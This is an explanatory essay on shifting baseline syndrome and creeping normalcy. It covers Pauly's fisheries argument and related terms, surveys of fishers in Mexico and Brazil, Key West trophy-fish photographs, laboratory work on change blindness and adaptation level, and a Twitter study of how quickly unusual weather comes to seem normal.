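# Shifting baseline syndrome and creeping normalcy: how gradual decline comes to seem normal

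## What the terms mean and where they came from

Shifting baseline syndrome is the drift of people's idea of normal toward the conditions they currently live with, even where earlier conditions were far better. The name comes from a one-page essay by the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it finds at the start of its career as the baseline, which is the state that a person or institution treats as normal and measures change against. Stocks fall during that career, but the next generation takes the smaller stocks as its own baseline and so counts only later losses. He thought this led the profession to understate the losses from overfishing and to set its targets for rebuilding stocks too low.

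Pauly cited an estimate that the exploitable biomass off Atlantic Canada (the total weight of fish and other sea life worth catching) had fallen to under 10% of its level two centuries earlier. Some rough arithmetic shows how experts could overlook a loss of that size. Suppose that a career lasts 40 years and that the stock shrinks at a steady rate. Two centuries span five careers, and to end at a tenth of its original size the stock must lose about 37% during each one (0.63 to the fifth power is roughly 0.1). Each scientist therefore sees a fall of a bit over a third, rather than the full 90%. The example is simplified, since real stocks do not shrink steadily and there were no fisheries scientists in 1795, but it shows the mechanism Pauly had in mind. In a later essay for The Solutions Journal, he wrote that the full loss becomes visible only when someone combines the declines that successive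 generations noted.

The "anecdotes" of the title were Pauly's proposed remedy. In the 1920s, the grandfather of a Danish colleague set mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed when bluefin tuna got tangled in them, because he had no market for tuna. By the 1990s, a young biologist would have had little reason to connect the Kattegat with bluefin. Pauly thought the grandfather's account was as factual as a temperature reading, and that his field lacked any accepted way to use it. Astronomers and oceanographers use old records of the sky and sea, but fisheries scientists tended to dismiss such evidence. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation* (2017), an interview on the conservation group's website, he was still complaining that astronomers will use an eclipse recorded in a Sumerian or Chinese document, while his colleagues refuse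 a record of a fish bigger than today's.

The colleagues' position has some merit. Old accounts can be badly unreliable because people are more likely to record extraordinary catches than ordinary ones. A manager who trusts these accounts may set the wrong catch limits. Most modern stock assessments also account for the past, either by including historical catches or by estimating how depleted a stock already was when good data begin.

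The essay also didn't test anything. Pauly told Oceana that he wrote it quickly because the journal's editor needed to fill a page that another author had failed to deliver. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) counted 1,560 citations of the essay by March 2023, in fields ranging from oil spills to the study of how people use plants, though they think researchers still make too little use of information from the past. The citations are a sign that people found the idea useful, but they don't show that baselines really drift in this way. To find that out, researchers had to ask fishers and villagers what they thought was normal.

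### Earlier and parallel versions

Parts of the idea are older. Alleway and colleagues found an example from 1903, when H. C. Dannevig, the superintendent of fisheries investigations in Australia, looked at what fishers said about the Murray cod, the biggest fish in the Murray River. Their answers on whether the supply was the "same as before" or "falling off" varied with their age, and Dannevig wrote of the "remarkable evenness in the gradual change of opinion from the younger to the older".

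Some histories start instead with the landscape architect Ian McHarg, who in his 1969 book *Design With Nature* compared the modern landscape with the one on which ancient peoples had lived. The link is loose, because McHarg was making the comparison with a distant past that people with a shifted baseline fail to make.

Robert Pyle, a butterfly specialist, came closer with his idea of the "extinction of experience". Two essays with that title give different origins for the phrase. The one in The Nature of Cities dates it to 1975, and the Nature Institute's traces it to Pyle's 1993 book *The Thunder Tree*. In the passage that The Nature of Cities quotes, Pyle argues that as cities lose their wildlife, city people have less contact with it, notice it less and care about it less, and their apathy lets more of it disappear.

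The psychologist Peter Kahn and his co-author Batya Friedman independently reached much the same idea as Pauly in the same year. Kahn recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* that two-thirds of the 72 children they had interviewed in inner-city Houston knew about pollution, but only a third thought Houston had any. Kahn calls the effect environmental generational amnesia. In *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026), he defines it as each generation building its idea of a normal natural world from the environment of its childhood.

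In their review *Shifting baseline syndrome*, the ecologists Soga and Gaston treat Kahn's term and Pauly's as synonyms. That is mostly right, but the two terms describe baselines formed at different ages. Pauly's scientists set theirs as adults, with professional training and access to a library, while the children Kahn studied had only their own experience of Houston to go on.

### One river, four terms

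Several terms describe this sort of forgetting, and people mix them up. Fishing on the Murray River is a convenient example. A company began commercial fishing there in 1855, and within eight years a newspaper was complaining that fish had become scarce in the area. Catches were dropping by the early 1880s, large-scale fishing stopped being profitable in the mid-1930s, and a two-year survey in the mid-1990s caught no Murray cod at any of its 20 sites on the river. A hypothetical family living on the bank might include a man who started fishing in 1880 and his granddaughter, who started in 1930.

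*Generational amnesia* occurs when older people don't pass on their knowledge of past conditions. The granddaughter takes the thin catches of 1930 as normal because nobody told her about 1880. Strictly speaking, she hasn't forgotten the earlier catches, since she never knew about them. In her case the knowledge was lost over decades, but it can happen faster. In 2008 a researcher returned to the Yangtze to interview fishing communities about the baiji, a river dolphin that a survey had failed to find two years before. Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010) reported that the animal was already in danger of being forgotten locally.

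The grandfather would have *personal amnesia* if he came to believe that the river had always been like this, because he would have forgotten the big catches he saw himself. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* defines the term more loosely, as any mismatch between the change a person perceives and the change that happened. That definition would also cover a grandfather who remembers more cod than the river ever held. He is making the opposite mistake, which is better called a "memory illusion", meaning a false memory of the past.

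Jared Diamond added two more terms in his 2005 book *Collapse*. *Creeping normalcy* concerns what the grandfather can notice as the decline happens. Suppose his catch falls by 2% a year on average but swings by 30% between a wet year and a dry one. No single season looks like part of a trend, and his idea of a decent year falls with the catch. After 35 years he is catching half as much. Creeping normalcy is a failure to notice the decline, so it can happen even if he remembers last season perfectly.

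With *landscape amnesia*, he has forgotten by 1930 how different the place was in 1880, because the river looked much the same from one year to the next. An old photograph surprises him. Diamond's term overlaps heavily with personal amnesia, but it includes a cause, which is that each year's change is slight. Personal amnesia can also follow a sudden change, as when a man forgets what a valley looked like before a dam flooded it in one summer.

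Many people now use "creeping normalcy" for any large change that gets through in small steps, even when everybody notices it. For example, if the authorities license ten more boats every year, someone may see and remember every licence but never think that ten boats are worth a fight. A logbook helps people who forget, and a long-run average helps people who cannot pick out the trend, but neither would do much for this person, who already has the facts.

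### Whether the fish declined or the standard did

All of these terms describe how people see a decline, though writers also use "shifting baseline" for the decline itself. In an invented example, a river held 100 tonnes of cod in 1855 and holds 20 now, a loss of 80 tonnes. An angler whose baseline is 30 tonnes thinks the loss is 10, and she misses the other 70 because her baseline has shifted. If everyone along the river still had 100 tonnes in mind, the cod would have declined just as much, but no baseline would have shifted.

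Soga and Gaston treat environmental degradation as a condition for the syndrome to occur, but they attribute the syndrome itself to people lacking data on the past, spending less time in nature, and knowing less about it. Other writing separates the syndrome from the degradation less carefully. Alleway and colleagues speak of "cognitive and ecological baselines", both of which can vary over time, and they present Dannevig's remark of 1903 as an early reference to drifting baselines. But Dannevig said that "the natural supply of the Murray cod" was drifting. He took the spread of opinion between young and old as evidence about the fish, though a researcher today might well take it as evidence about the fishers. The same answers fit either reading, and distinguishing between them requires a record of the cod that does not depend on opinion.

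In a later review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) use the term "perceived environmental baseline" for the environmental state that an individual uses as a reference point. The term is clumsier than "baseline", but it is less likely to be mistaken for a measured quantity, such as a number of fish.

Baselines can also shift as things get better. Pauly's own example, in The Solutions Journal, is smoking in enclosed public places, which was everywhere in the 1960s. Now people, especially young people, cannot understand how anyone put up with it, and Pauly is glad of the shift. Soga and Gaston mention "lifting baselines" in recovering environments. So evidence that a standard has moved does not by itself show that anything got worse, let alone that people ought to want the old standard back.

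Institutions also have baselines. They often use fixed baselines, which refer to a stated date or period and so don't move as conditions change. A fixed baseline guards against further drift but doesn't account for earlier losses. Pauly complained to Oceana that American plans for rebuilding fish stocks usually aim for the level of the 1980s, by which time foreign fleets had overexploited those stocks and some had collapsed. The environmental writer George Monbiot, interviewed with him, made the same complaint about the North Sea, where the baseline is 1970 and mechanised fishing had by his estimate already gone on for more than a century.

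Monbiot applies the idea to politics as well as nature. He told Oceana that people accept tyranny and the erosion of democracy because "you normalize whatever surrounds you". This is an analogy, and he offered no test of it. Some researchers now worry that people could lose human agency in small steps as AI systems take over one function after another. Human agency here means people's effective ability to make, understand, contest and reverse the decisions that shape their lives and institutions. Would people come to see each stage of that loss as normal, as the granddaughter does with her thin catches, and is there any sign that they have begun to?

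## How each generation starts from a lower standard

Like the granddaughter on the Murray, anyone who starts fishing partway through a decline has only older people's word for what came before. In time those people retire and die. They may never have told younger fishers what they remembered, or the younger fishers may have thought they were exaggerating.

Most of this is bound to happen wherever a stock is falling, since newcomers eventually replace those who saw it when it was larger. The exception is the passing down of knowledge, which may or may not happen.

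### Four careers on a shrinking stock

Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes falls by 2% a year, and fishers' careers last 30 years. The rate is plausible. *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California* (2008), which draws on the knowledge of 49 Mexican fishers, puts the decline in fishery resources there at 60% or more over 50 years, or at least about 1.8% a year.

An imaginary fish stock that shrinks by 2% a year loses about 45% of its fish over a 30-year career (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). Each later cohort (the group of fishers who start at the same time) sees the same percentage decline. After four successive careers, or 120 years, the stock has fallen by about 91% (0.98^120 ≈ 0.09). The fourth cohort would still put the loss at about 45%, because they would compare the stock with its size when they started fishing.

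Now suppose that each cohort passes on half of what it knows. A simple way to model this is to put a newcomer's baseline halfway between the previous cohort's baseline and the stock she finds on her first day. More generally, if *p* is the share of knowledge that gets through:

new baseline = *p* × previous baseline + (1 − *p*) × current stock

Here *p* is the weight each cohort gives to the previous cohort's baseline. If *p* is 0, each cohort bases its standard only on what it finds, and if *p* is 1, the baseline never changes. With *p* at 0.5, a second cohort that finds 545 tonnes and hears from the first that 1,000 was normal sets its baseline at 773 tonnes.

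| Cohort | Stock at start of career (tonnes) | Stock at end (tonnes) | True loss since the beginning | Perceived loss, *p* = 0 | Baseline, *p* = 0.5 (tonnes) | Perceived loss, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 545 | 45% | 45% | 1,000 | 45% |
| Second | 545 | 298 | 70% | 45% | 773 | 61% |
| Third | 298 | 162 | 84% | 45% | 535 | 70% |
| Fourth | 162 | 89 | 91% | 45% | 349 | 75% |

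Passing on half the knowledge raises the fourth cohort's estimate of the loss from 45% to 75%, which is much nearer the truth. But its baseline is still only about a third of the original stock. The first cohort's knowledge loses half its weight at each of the three handovers, so it counts for an eighth of the fourth cohort's baseline.

In the model, each cohort passes on a fraction *p* of its knowledge of the original stock, while the stock itself shrinks to 0.545 of its previous size. If *p* is less than 0.545, the loss that people perceive levels off, however far the stock falls. With a quarter of the knowledge getting through, no cohort would ever put the loss above about 61%, even when the fish were almost gone. When the decline is slower, more knowledge has to get through to prevent this. At 1% a year, 74% of the stock survives each career, so about three-quarters of the knowledge would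 have to get through for people's sense of the loss to keep up in the long run.

Real knowledge does not halve this neatly. Perhaps half of the newcomers believe the whole story and the other half believe none of it. The average baseline would be the same, but half the boats would have someone aboard who knew about the earlier conditions. Real cohorts also overlap, so a newcomer works beside people who started five or twenty years earlier and has many chances to ask them about the past.

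### What fishers of different ages remember

*Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) noted that Pauly's idea was widely accepted but had never been tested quantitatively. Its survey covered 108 fishers from three generations in a part of Mexico where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

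The best-day figures are mainly evidence of a decline in grouper. Older fishers have had more days to choose from and may exaggerate their best one, but this is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference. Other researchers now use such answers as a rough measure of fish abundance. *Six decades of fishery change inferred from fishers' recollections* reconstructs a population trend from people's most productive days. There is also separate evidence that large fish declined. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Study Reveals Impacts of Fisheries on Gulf of California Coastal Marine Ecosystems*, sharks and several kinds of large grouper were among the most important catches in the gulf in the 1970s but had become rare by 2000. The number of gillnets rose dramatically over that period.

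The lists of depleted species come closer to measuring perception, but they are hard to interpret. A man who has fished for 50 years has seen more species decline than a man who has fished for five, so he would name more of them even if both had an accurate idea of the sea's past. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found no sign that losses had slowed for the younger fishers, who may have named fewer species only because they had fewer years in which to see declines.

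Their more telling finding is that few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had ever been productive. These conditions existed before the young fishers started, but older people in the same communities could still remember them.

Ainsworth, in *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* (2011), dealt with part of this difficulty by asking everyone about the same years. Interviewers had 81 fishers, aged 20 to 89, rate the abundance of different animals as low, medium or high in each decade since 1950. Older fishers reported a greater relative decline since 1970 than younger ones did. A 20-year-old has no memories of the 1970s, so any rating he gave for that decade must have come from hearsay or guesswork. Younger fishers apparently believed that fish had once been more abundant, but by a smaller margin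 than older fishers reported. The model produces roughly the same result when some of the older generation's knowledge is passed on.

The fullest comparison comes from Arraial do Cabo, a Brazilian fishing village. For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014), Bender, Machado and colleagues interviewed 214 fishermen there and grouped them by experience. Among line fishermen, beginners named an average of 2 overexploited species, those with 16 to 30 years' experience named 5.5, and those with more than 30 years named 10.5. The three groups named an average of 2, 4.5 and 11.3 depleted sites, respectively.

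The evidence mostly supports the older men's accounts of the fish. Line fishermen considered 1,200 kg of bluefish a good catch in the 1960s, and 370 kg a great one by the time of the interviews. The port's records also show that bluefish catches per hour of fishing trended downward from 1992 to 2008. Divers counting fish on the reefs found fewer groupers over the years, and after 1995 they recorded no greenbeak parrotfish, the largest of Brazil's parrotfishes, along their survey lines.

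The difference in perception is especially clear for one shark, *Carcharhinus maculipinnis*. Of the older fishermen who worked with beach seines (nets that crews draw around a passing school), 73% considered it overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Besides listing few losses, the beginners had an explanation for this shark's absence that involved no decline. The paper's port records and dive counts don't cover the shark, so the claim that fishing made it scarce rests on the older fishermen's accounts.

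About 83% of all the fishermen recognised that exploited fish had declined. Only 37 did not, so at least 33 of the 70 beginners must have known about the decline. But the beginners seem to have underestimated how many species it affected.

Changes in what people fish for may have helped hide the losses. As the large fish dwindled, fishermen turned to species they had once ignored or used as bait. Among the spearfishermen, only beginners named surgeonfish as a target. A reef with plenty of surgeonfish may look decent to someone who has always speared them.

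The findings on spearfishermen also call for caution. Spearfishing in Brazil was only about 50 years old, so Bender and colleagues counted divers as experienced after 15 years and as beginners if they had fewer than 8. Experienced divers named an average of 8.9 overexploited species and beginners 1.4, but some of them must have started only a decade or so apart, which is a short time for one generation to replace another. Some of the gap probably reflects the time it takes to learn about a reef. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* (Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues, 2013) raises a similar possibility about plants, that older people may know more simply because they have had longer to learn.

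### Trophies in Key West

Photographs record past catches without relying on memory. From 1956 to 1985, a professional photographer in Key West, Florida, photographed the biggest fish that passengers caught on charter-boat day trips. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, analysed 865 fish from these pictures and another 410 that she photographed at the same docks in 2007. The fish hung on a display board whose size had not changed, so she could use it to measure each fish's length and estimate its weight from that.

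The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007. In the early pictures, large groupers made up two-thirds of the weight on the boards. By 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers, most of them a little over 30 cm long. The average shark length fell from nearly two metres to under one. Apart from the sharks, the fish got smaller mainly because passengers caught smaller kinds of fish, rather than smaller specimens of the same kinds.

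Some of the big fish are missing from the 2007 boards because it is no longer legal to keep them. Goliath grouper have been protected in Florida since 1990 and Nassau grouper since 1997. But when McClenachan excluded the protected species, the remaining trophy fish had still become smaller. The reef was already not pristine in the 1950s, because commercial crews had fished its sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and its large groupers since at least the 1880s.

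All of this evidence is about the fish. To judge what fishers perceived, McClenachan had only the ticket price and the number of customers. The price of a day's fishing, advertised in the photographs, stayed between $40 and $48 in 2007 dollars throughout, and the number of passengers per trip did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006. She interpreted this as a shifted baseline among recreational fishers but said the observations needed further analysis.

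Nobody asked the passengers what they thought a big fish was, so their buying tickets doesn't show that their standards had fallen. Many of them may have been tourists paying for a day at sea, who would have paid the same if they had known what people caught in 1957. Someone who knew all about the old groupers might also have bought a ticket, since no boat could still offer catches like those of the 1950s.

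The paper describes a custom that makes the shifted baseline more plausible. Passengers put a little money into a pool, and whoever caught the largest fish of the trip won it. Someone won every time, however small the fish had become, because each fish was compared only with the others on the boat.

### Children in Houston

The Key West evidence includes good measurements of the fish but hardly any of what people thought. *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (Kahn and Friedman, 1995) reports interviews with 72 Houston children in first, third and fifth grade, but hardly any measurements of the pollution around them. Far more of the children knew about pollution than thought that Houston had any. Most believed that polluting a waterway broke a moral obligation, so they weren't indifferent to it. Kahn adds that on many days the city smelled distinctly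 of oil from its refineries.

He argues that people need a cleaner place for comparison to recognise a polluted one, and that these children had little experience of cleaner places. He may well be right, but the children's understanding of the word "pollution" could matter as much as their baseline. A young child could learn at school that pollution happens to rivers and whales, and never connect the word with a smell she has known all her life.

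The interviews with children in Houston cover a single generation, so they can't show whether the children's parents and grandparents saw the city differently. The claim of generational amnesia depends on that difference, and on Houston having once been cleaner.

### Whether the knowledge gets through

The account assumes that older people's knowledge fails to reach the young. The evidence is mostly indirect. Researchers find that old and young people give different answers, and infer that the knowledge was not passed on. Bender and colleagues write cautiously of "possibly compromised knowledge transmission". *Do artisanal fishers perceive declining migratory shorebird populations?*, another Brazilian study, likewise suggests that poor communication between generations is one reason views of environmental damage varied with age. To test the assumption directly, researchers would have to find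 out what older people had told the young and how the young had interpreted it.

Silence and disbelief would produce the same gap. The marine biologist Callum Roberts, one of Sáenz-Arroyo's co-authors, attributes much of it to disbelief. In a preface on the University of York's page *Shifting Environmental Baselines*, he writes that people trust most in what they have seen for themselves, and so dismiss stories of giant fish and teeming seas as far-fetched. This isn't unreasonable, since fishermen have a reputation for exaggerating. If a young man's best day is a twenty-fifth of what an old man claims for his, exaggeration is the obvious explanation. As the stock falls, honest accounts of past catches become harder to believe, so *p* in the model might also drop.

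But knowledge of past abundance sometimes does reach younger people. Pew Charitable Trusts' *To help save Atlantic goliath grouper researchers turn to local fishers* (2025) describes a project on which Sáenz-Arroyo is a collaborator. It quotes a 24-year-old fisher from Puerto Ceiba, Mexico, who says that goliath grouper are now rarely seen in the lagoon, but that people used to catch them with a sack when they came to fish for oysters. He can't have seen much of this himself, and he keeps adding "they say". Still, he knows that the fish used to be common, which the beginners in Arraial do Cabo did not know about their shark.

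Research on plants offers a hint about when this happens. Hanazaki and colleagues reviewed 84 studies that compared what people of different ages knew about useful plants. In 54% of them, younger people knew less and someone mentioned, often only in passing, that plants were getting scarcer. The researchers counted this as evidence of a shifting baseline, which is a generous standard. In 7% of the studies, though, old and young knew about the same amount. Most of those studies concerned one or a few species that were very important to the local culture. People presumably keep talking about a plant they still use, or a fish as big as a goliath grouper, but may be more likely to stop talking about an unremarkable shark.

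Kahn doubts that telling people about the past is enough to correct a shifted baseline. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, he argues that Pauly and Diamond both assume historical records can do this, whereas a sense of normal formed in early childhood is much harder to change. He told Down To Earth, in *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, that even people who later learn about environmental problems still judge them against what they knew as children. If so, a person could believe the old figures and still not use them as a baseline. The Houston interviews don't test this, because they did not follow the children into adulthood. The young fisher's remark about the sacks also doesn't show how many groupers he would expect to find in a healthy lagoon.

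## How one person's sense of normal changes within a few years

Adults seem to revise at least some of their standards much faster than one generation replaces another, and for the weather a few years may be enough. Kahn's view that people keep the standard they formed in childhood implies slower change. Baselines could then drift only as fast as generations turn over, and the grandfather on the Murray would compare his catches with those of 1880 for the rest of his life.

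Someone living through a slow change may not notice it, or may see each year's conditions accurately but judge them against a standard that is also changing. Psychologists have studied both possibilities in the laboratory.

### Watching a change without seeing it

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change. Most demonstrations rely on a brief interruption, such as a blink, a cut in a film or a blank screen. In one, experimenters secretly replaced the person a participant was talking to, and the participant often didn't notice. Researchers generally assumed that the interruption was necessary, because a change in full view would attract attention.

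Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested whether people notice gradual changes. Participants watched photographs of ordinary scenes in which one object slowly appeared, disappeared or changed colour over 12 seconds. In one scene, the chimney of a house faded away. Participants knew that something would change and were looking for it, and at the end they clicked where they thought the change had happened.

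People who watched one picture gradually change into another found 64% of the objects that appeared or disappeared, but only 31% of the colour changes. A separate group, who saw the second picture replace the first instantly, found 97% of the object changes and 92% of the colour changes. Even the lower figures include some lucky guesses, since people who saw only one picture of each pair correctly guessed what would change 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. Large changes were no easier to find than small ones.

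The slow changes were visible to anyone who looked at the right spot. Simons and colleagues suggest that participants did not try to memorise the scene because they expected any visible change to attract their attention. Another group, who saw the two pictures with a blank screen in between, found more of the colour changes (41%), perhaps because they knew they would have to remember the first picture. One participant in a pilot study realised unprompted that memorising the picture would help, so they studied each one at the start and then kept their eyes closed until the change was over.

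The experiment shows that people can miss a change even when they are looking straight at the scene and trying to find it. A gradual change in a landscape is probably harder to catch, since most people aren't looking for it and many other things are changing at the same time. But the change in the experiment took twelve seconds, not a decade, and the result doesn't show that anyone's baseline shifted. People who missed the chimney had not come to think of houses without chimneys as normal.

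### Judging by a recent average

People who do notice a change still have to judge whether the new conditions are good, bad or ordinary. The psychologist Harry Helson proposed a theory of these judgements in *Adaptation-level as a basis for a quantitative theory of frames of reference* (1948). His "adaptation level" is the point on a scale that seems neutral to a person at a given moment. For someone lifting a series of weights, for example, it is the weight that feels neither heavy nor light.

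According to *Wörterbuch Psychologie* (1976), an East German dictionary of psychology, Helson's theory combines all earlier and surrounding stimuli into a single value, A. A person then judges a new stimulus by its ratio to A. Helson computed A as a weighted geometric mean of the stimuli.

Suppose someone lifts weights of 100, 200 and 400 grams, and each counts equally. The geometric mean is 200 grams, so the 200-gram weight feels neutral. If the experimenter replaces the 400-gram weight with a 50-gram one, the mean falls to 100 grams. The same 200-gram weight is now twice the neutral value and should feel heavy.

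The adaptation level, the point a person judges as neutral, changes with new experiences. If recent experiences count most, it behaves like a running average, and a person whose conditions slowly worsen will keep finding them roughly neutral, even without forgetting how things used to be. An angler may remember a huge catch from 20 years ago in detail and still call this week's catch decent because it resembles last month's. Personal amnesia would mean that she had forgotten the earlier conditions, and showing that requires evidence from people who lived through a documented change.

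The theory does not by itself specify how far back the average reaches. The relevant past might be a few minutes for weights in a laboratory, but could in principle be a whole lifetime for the climate.

### Two billion tweets

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated the length of this period from Americans' tweets. They collected all 2.18 billion tweets with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, posted by 12.8 million users. They counted a tweet as being about the weather if it contained any word from a list of weather words, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this worked.

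They then compared the number of weather tweets in each county and week with the temperature. They judged how unusual a temperature was against a fixed baseline, the average for that county and week of the year over 1981–1990, the first decade in their temperature data. Since then, some counties had warmed more than others, and a county might have warmed in March but cooled in November. These differences let the researchers test whether people react less to an unusual temperature when they have experienced it often in recent years.

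Many other things affect how much people tweet about the weather. The regression therefore controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users, as well as for lasting differences between counties, each state's usual seasonal patterns and nationwide changes from year to year.

People tweeted more about a given temperature when it was unusual for the place and time of year. In counties that had been warmer than the 1980s average over the previous five years, people tweeted less about warmth and more about cold.

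Moore and colleagues used a distributed-lag model, a regression that estimates a separate effect for each past year, to find out which past years affect how people react to present weather. For the second week of January in one county, for example, the model estimates how the number of weather tweets depends on how unusual the temperature is that week and how unusual it was in the same week of each of the previous 15 years. If unusual cold this January produces extra tweets, but unusual cold three Januaries ago reduces them, the earlier cold has made the present cold less surprising. Adding up the effects shows how people would react to the same cold if it came back every year.

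In the coldest quarter of the data, people at first commented more when a week was 3°C colder than the 1980s average, but this increase disappeared after more than five consecutive years of such cold. The change was explained by the weather two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. People seemed to get used to hot, humid weeks even faster, though the estimates were less precise. When the researchers included hot places with dry air, the initial reaction to heat was smaller and the results were much less certain.

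The range of two to eight years is only a rough estimate. Moore and colleagues based it only on cold weeks, because the estimates for those weeks were more precise and implied slower updating. The range also leaves out the previous year, which people presumably remember best. That omission may partly result from the model, which makes the effect of past weather change smoothly from one year to the next.

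### Used to it, but no happier

People might stop remarking on extreme temperatures for two reasons. They may have adapted, by buying an air conditioner or a better coat, so that the weather no longer bothers them, which would be good news. Or they may have come to expect the weather while it bothers them as much as ever.

Moore and colleagues tried to determine whether people were adapting to the weather or had only stopped commenting on it. They used two standard word-scoring tools to measure how positive or negative the language was in tweets that did not mention the weather. Earlier research had found that people's tweets are gloomier when it is very hot or very cold. If people were adapting, this effect should have faded along with the comments about the weather.

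Even after five to ten years of repeated unusual temperatures, people's tweets were still more negative when cold weeks were unusually cold or hot and humid weeks were unusually hot. The researchers concluded that people had normalized the weather without adapting to it, and compared them to the frog in the fable that stays in slowly heating water. In UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore said that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it."

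This fits Helson's theory only in part. If people judged their comfort against a running average too, the tenth hot summer should have felt neutral. It seems that what they thought worth mentioning changed with recent weather, while the effect on their mood stayed much the same. However, the mood scores are crude and might miss slight adaptation. People could also have adapted in ways that protect their health without making them more cheerful.

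A bigger problem is that we can't tell from a tweet what its writer considers normal. People tend to post about what is new. After a fifth mild December, someone may know that Decembers used to be colder but have nothing to add to what she tweeted in the first four. She would then tweet less about the weather, just as she would if her baseline had shifted.

People who share their location on Twitter are also not representative of Americans, and the study followed counties over time rather than individuals, so some users may have lived elsewhere during the earlier years. News coverage might explain part of the result, if editors lose interest in repeated heatwaves and their readers do too, although media organisations themselves wrote less than 5% of the tweets the researchers inspected. The results concern average temperatures, and a flood or wildfire may stay remarkable for much longer.

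Moore and colleagues also looked beyond Twitter, at the share of people in each county who believed in climate change. That share was related to how temperatures compared with those of the past few years, even after they controlled for the total warming since the 1980s. They describe this as an initial result, but it suggests that recent weather affects more than what people post.

### Why a steady trend always feels the same

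Suppose that people do judge the present against a weighted average of past years. Let *w*(*k*) be the weight on the year *k* years ago, with the weights adding up to 1. Then:

baseline this year = sum over *k* of *w*(*k*) × temperature *k* years ago

If the temperature rises by a steady *r* degrees a year, then *k* years ago it was *r* × *k* degrees lower than now. The baseline is therefore lower than the present temperature by *r* times the weighted average of *k*, which is just the average age of the memories that make up the baseline:

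perceived change = yearly rate × average age of the memories

Under this formula, perceived warming doesn't depend on when the warming started. If temperatures rise by 0.03°C a year and the memories that define normal are five years old on average, the present feels 0.15°C warmer than normal, whether the total warming is 0.3°C after ten years or 1.5°C after 50. The average age would be five if the years from two to eight back counted equally. Moore and colleagues found that the more recent of these years counted most, so the true average is probably a little lower, and the perceived warming smaller.

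A longer memory only partly solves the problem. Someone who compared each year with the average of the previous 30 would perceive about 0.47°C of warming, because those years are, on average, 15.5 years in the past. If warming continued at the same rate, she would still perceive 0.47°C a century later.

The table shows the effect of changes in the rate of warming, assuming that everyone compares the present with the temperature exactly five years earlier. In one case the warming continues at 0.03°C a year, in another the rate doubles after year 25, and in the last the warming stops after year 25.

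| Year | Steady: total warming | Steady: perceived | Rate doubles: total warming | Rate doubles: perceived | Warming stops: total warming | Warming stops: perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30°C | 0.15°C | 0.30°C | 0.15°C | 0.30°C | 0.15°C |
| 25 | 0.75°C | 0.15°C | 0.75°C | 0.15°C | 0.75°C | 0.15°C |
| 30 | 0.90°C | 0.15°C | 1.05°C | 0.30°C | 0.75°C | 0°C |
| 50 | 1.50°C | 0.15°C | 2.25°C | 0.30°C | 0.75°C | 0°C |

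People in this model notice when warming speeds up but not how much has accumulated. When the rate of warming doubles, the warming they perceive doubles within five years, then levels off while the real warming continues. Even a slowdown would feel like an improvement, though temperatures would still be rising. When warming stops, the climate feels normal again within five years, although temperatures remain at their peak.

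In practice, people might miss the acceleration too. If temperatures swing by half a degree from one year to the next, an extra 0.15°C is hard to spot. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of this century's American climate under very high emissions. The warming was very large compared with 1981–2010, but only slightly above zero compared with the moving baseline. By that measure, on average 26% of years seemed cooler than normal.

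The same reasoning applies to a steady percentage decline if people think in ratios, as Helson proposed. If the grandfather whose catch falls by 2% a year compared each year with his memory of five years earlier, every year would look about 10% below normal (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90), even after 35 years, when he has lost half his catch. In the earlier model of four fishing careers, each cohort kept the standard from its first day and so perceived a 45% loss by the end of its career. If people revise their standards every few years, even the first cohort will badly underestimate the decline.

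Real fishermen evidently don't forget their old standards as completely as this. The experienced men in Arraial do Cabo could still describe a good bluefish catch from the 1960s. Perhaps people keep better track of something they depend on for a living. The interviewers also asked them directly about the past, whereas Twitter users comment on the heat without being asked to think back. So people may be aware of a long-run change when asked about it, but still judge by the past few years when they react spontaneously.

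A person would perceive more of the warming if her baseline kept even a little of the original climate. If a tenth of the baseline's weight stayed on that climate and the rest went to memories averaging five years old, she would perceive 0.285°C of warming after 50 years of steady warming, instead of 0.15°C. More importantly, the figure would keep rising as long as the warming continued.

### When examples become rarer or more common

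People judge temperatures and catches on a scale, but they also sort things into categories, such as safe or dangerous. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes seven experiments that tested whether the boundary of a category moves when examples of it become rarer.

In the simplest experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 came from the blue end of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students kept seeing equal numbers from the two ends, and their judgements barely changed.

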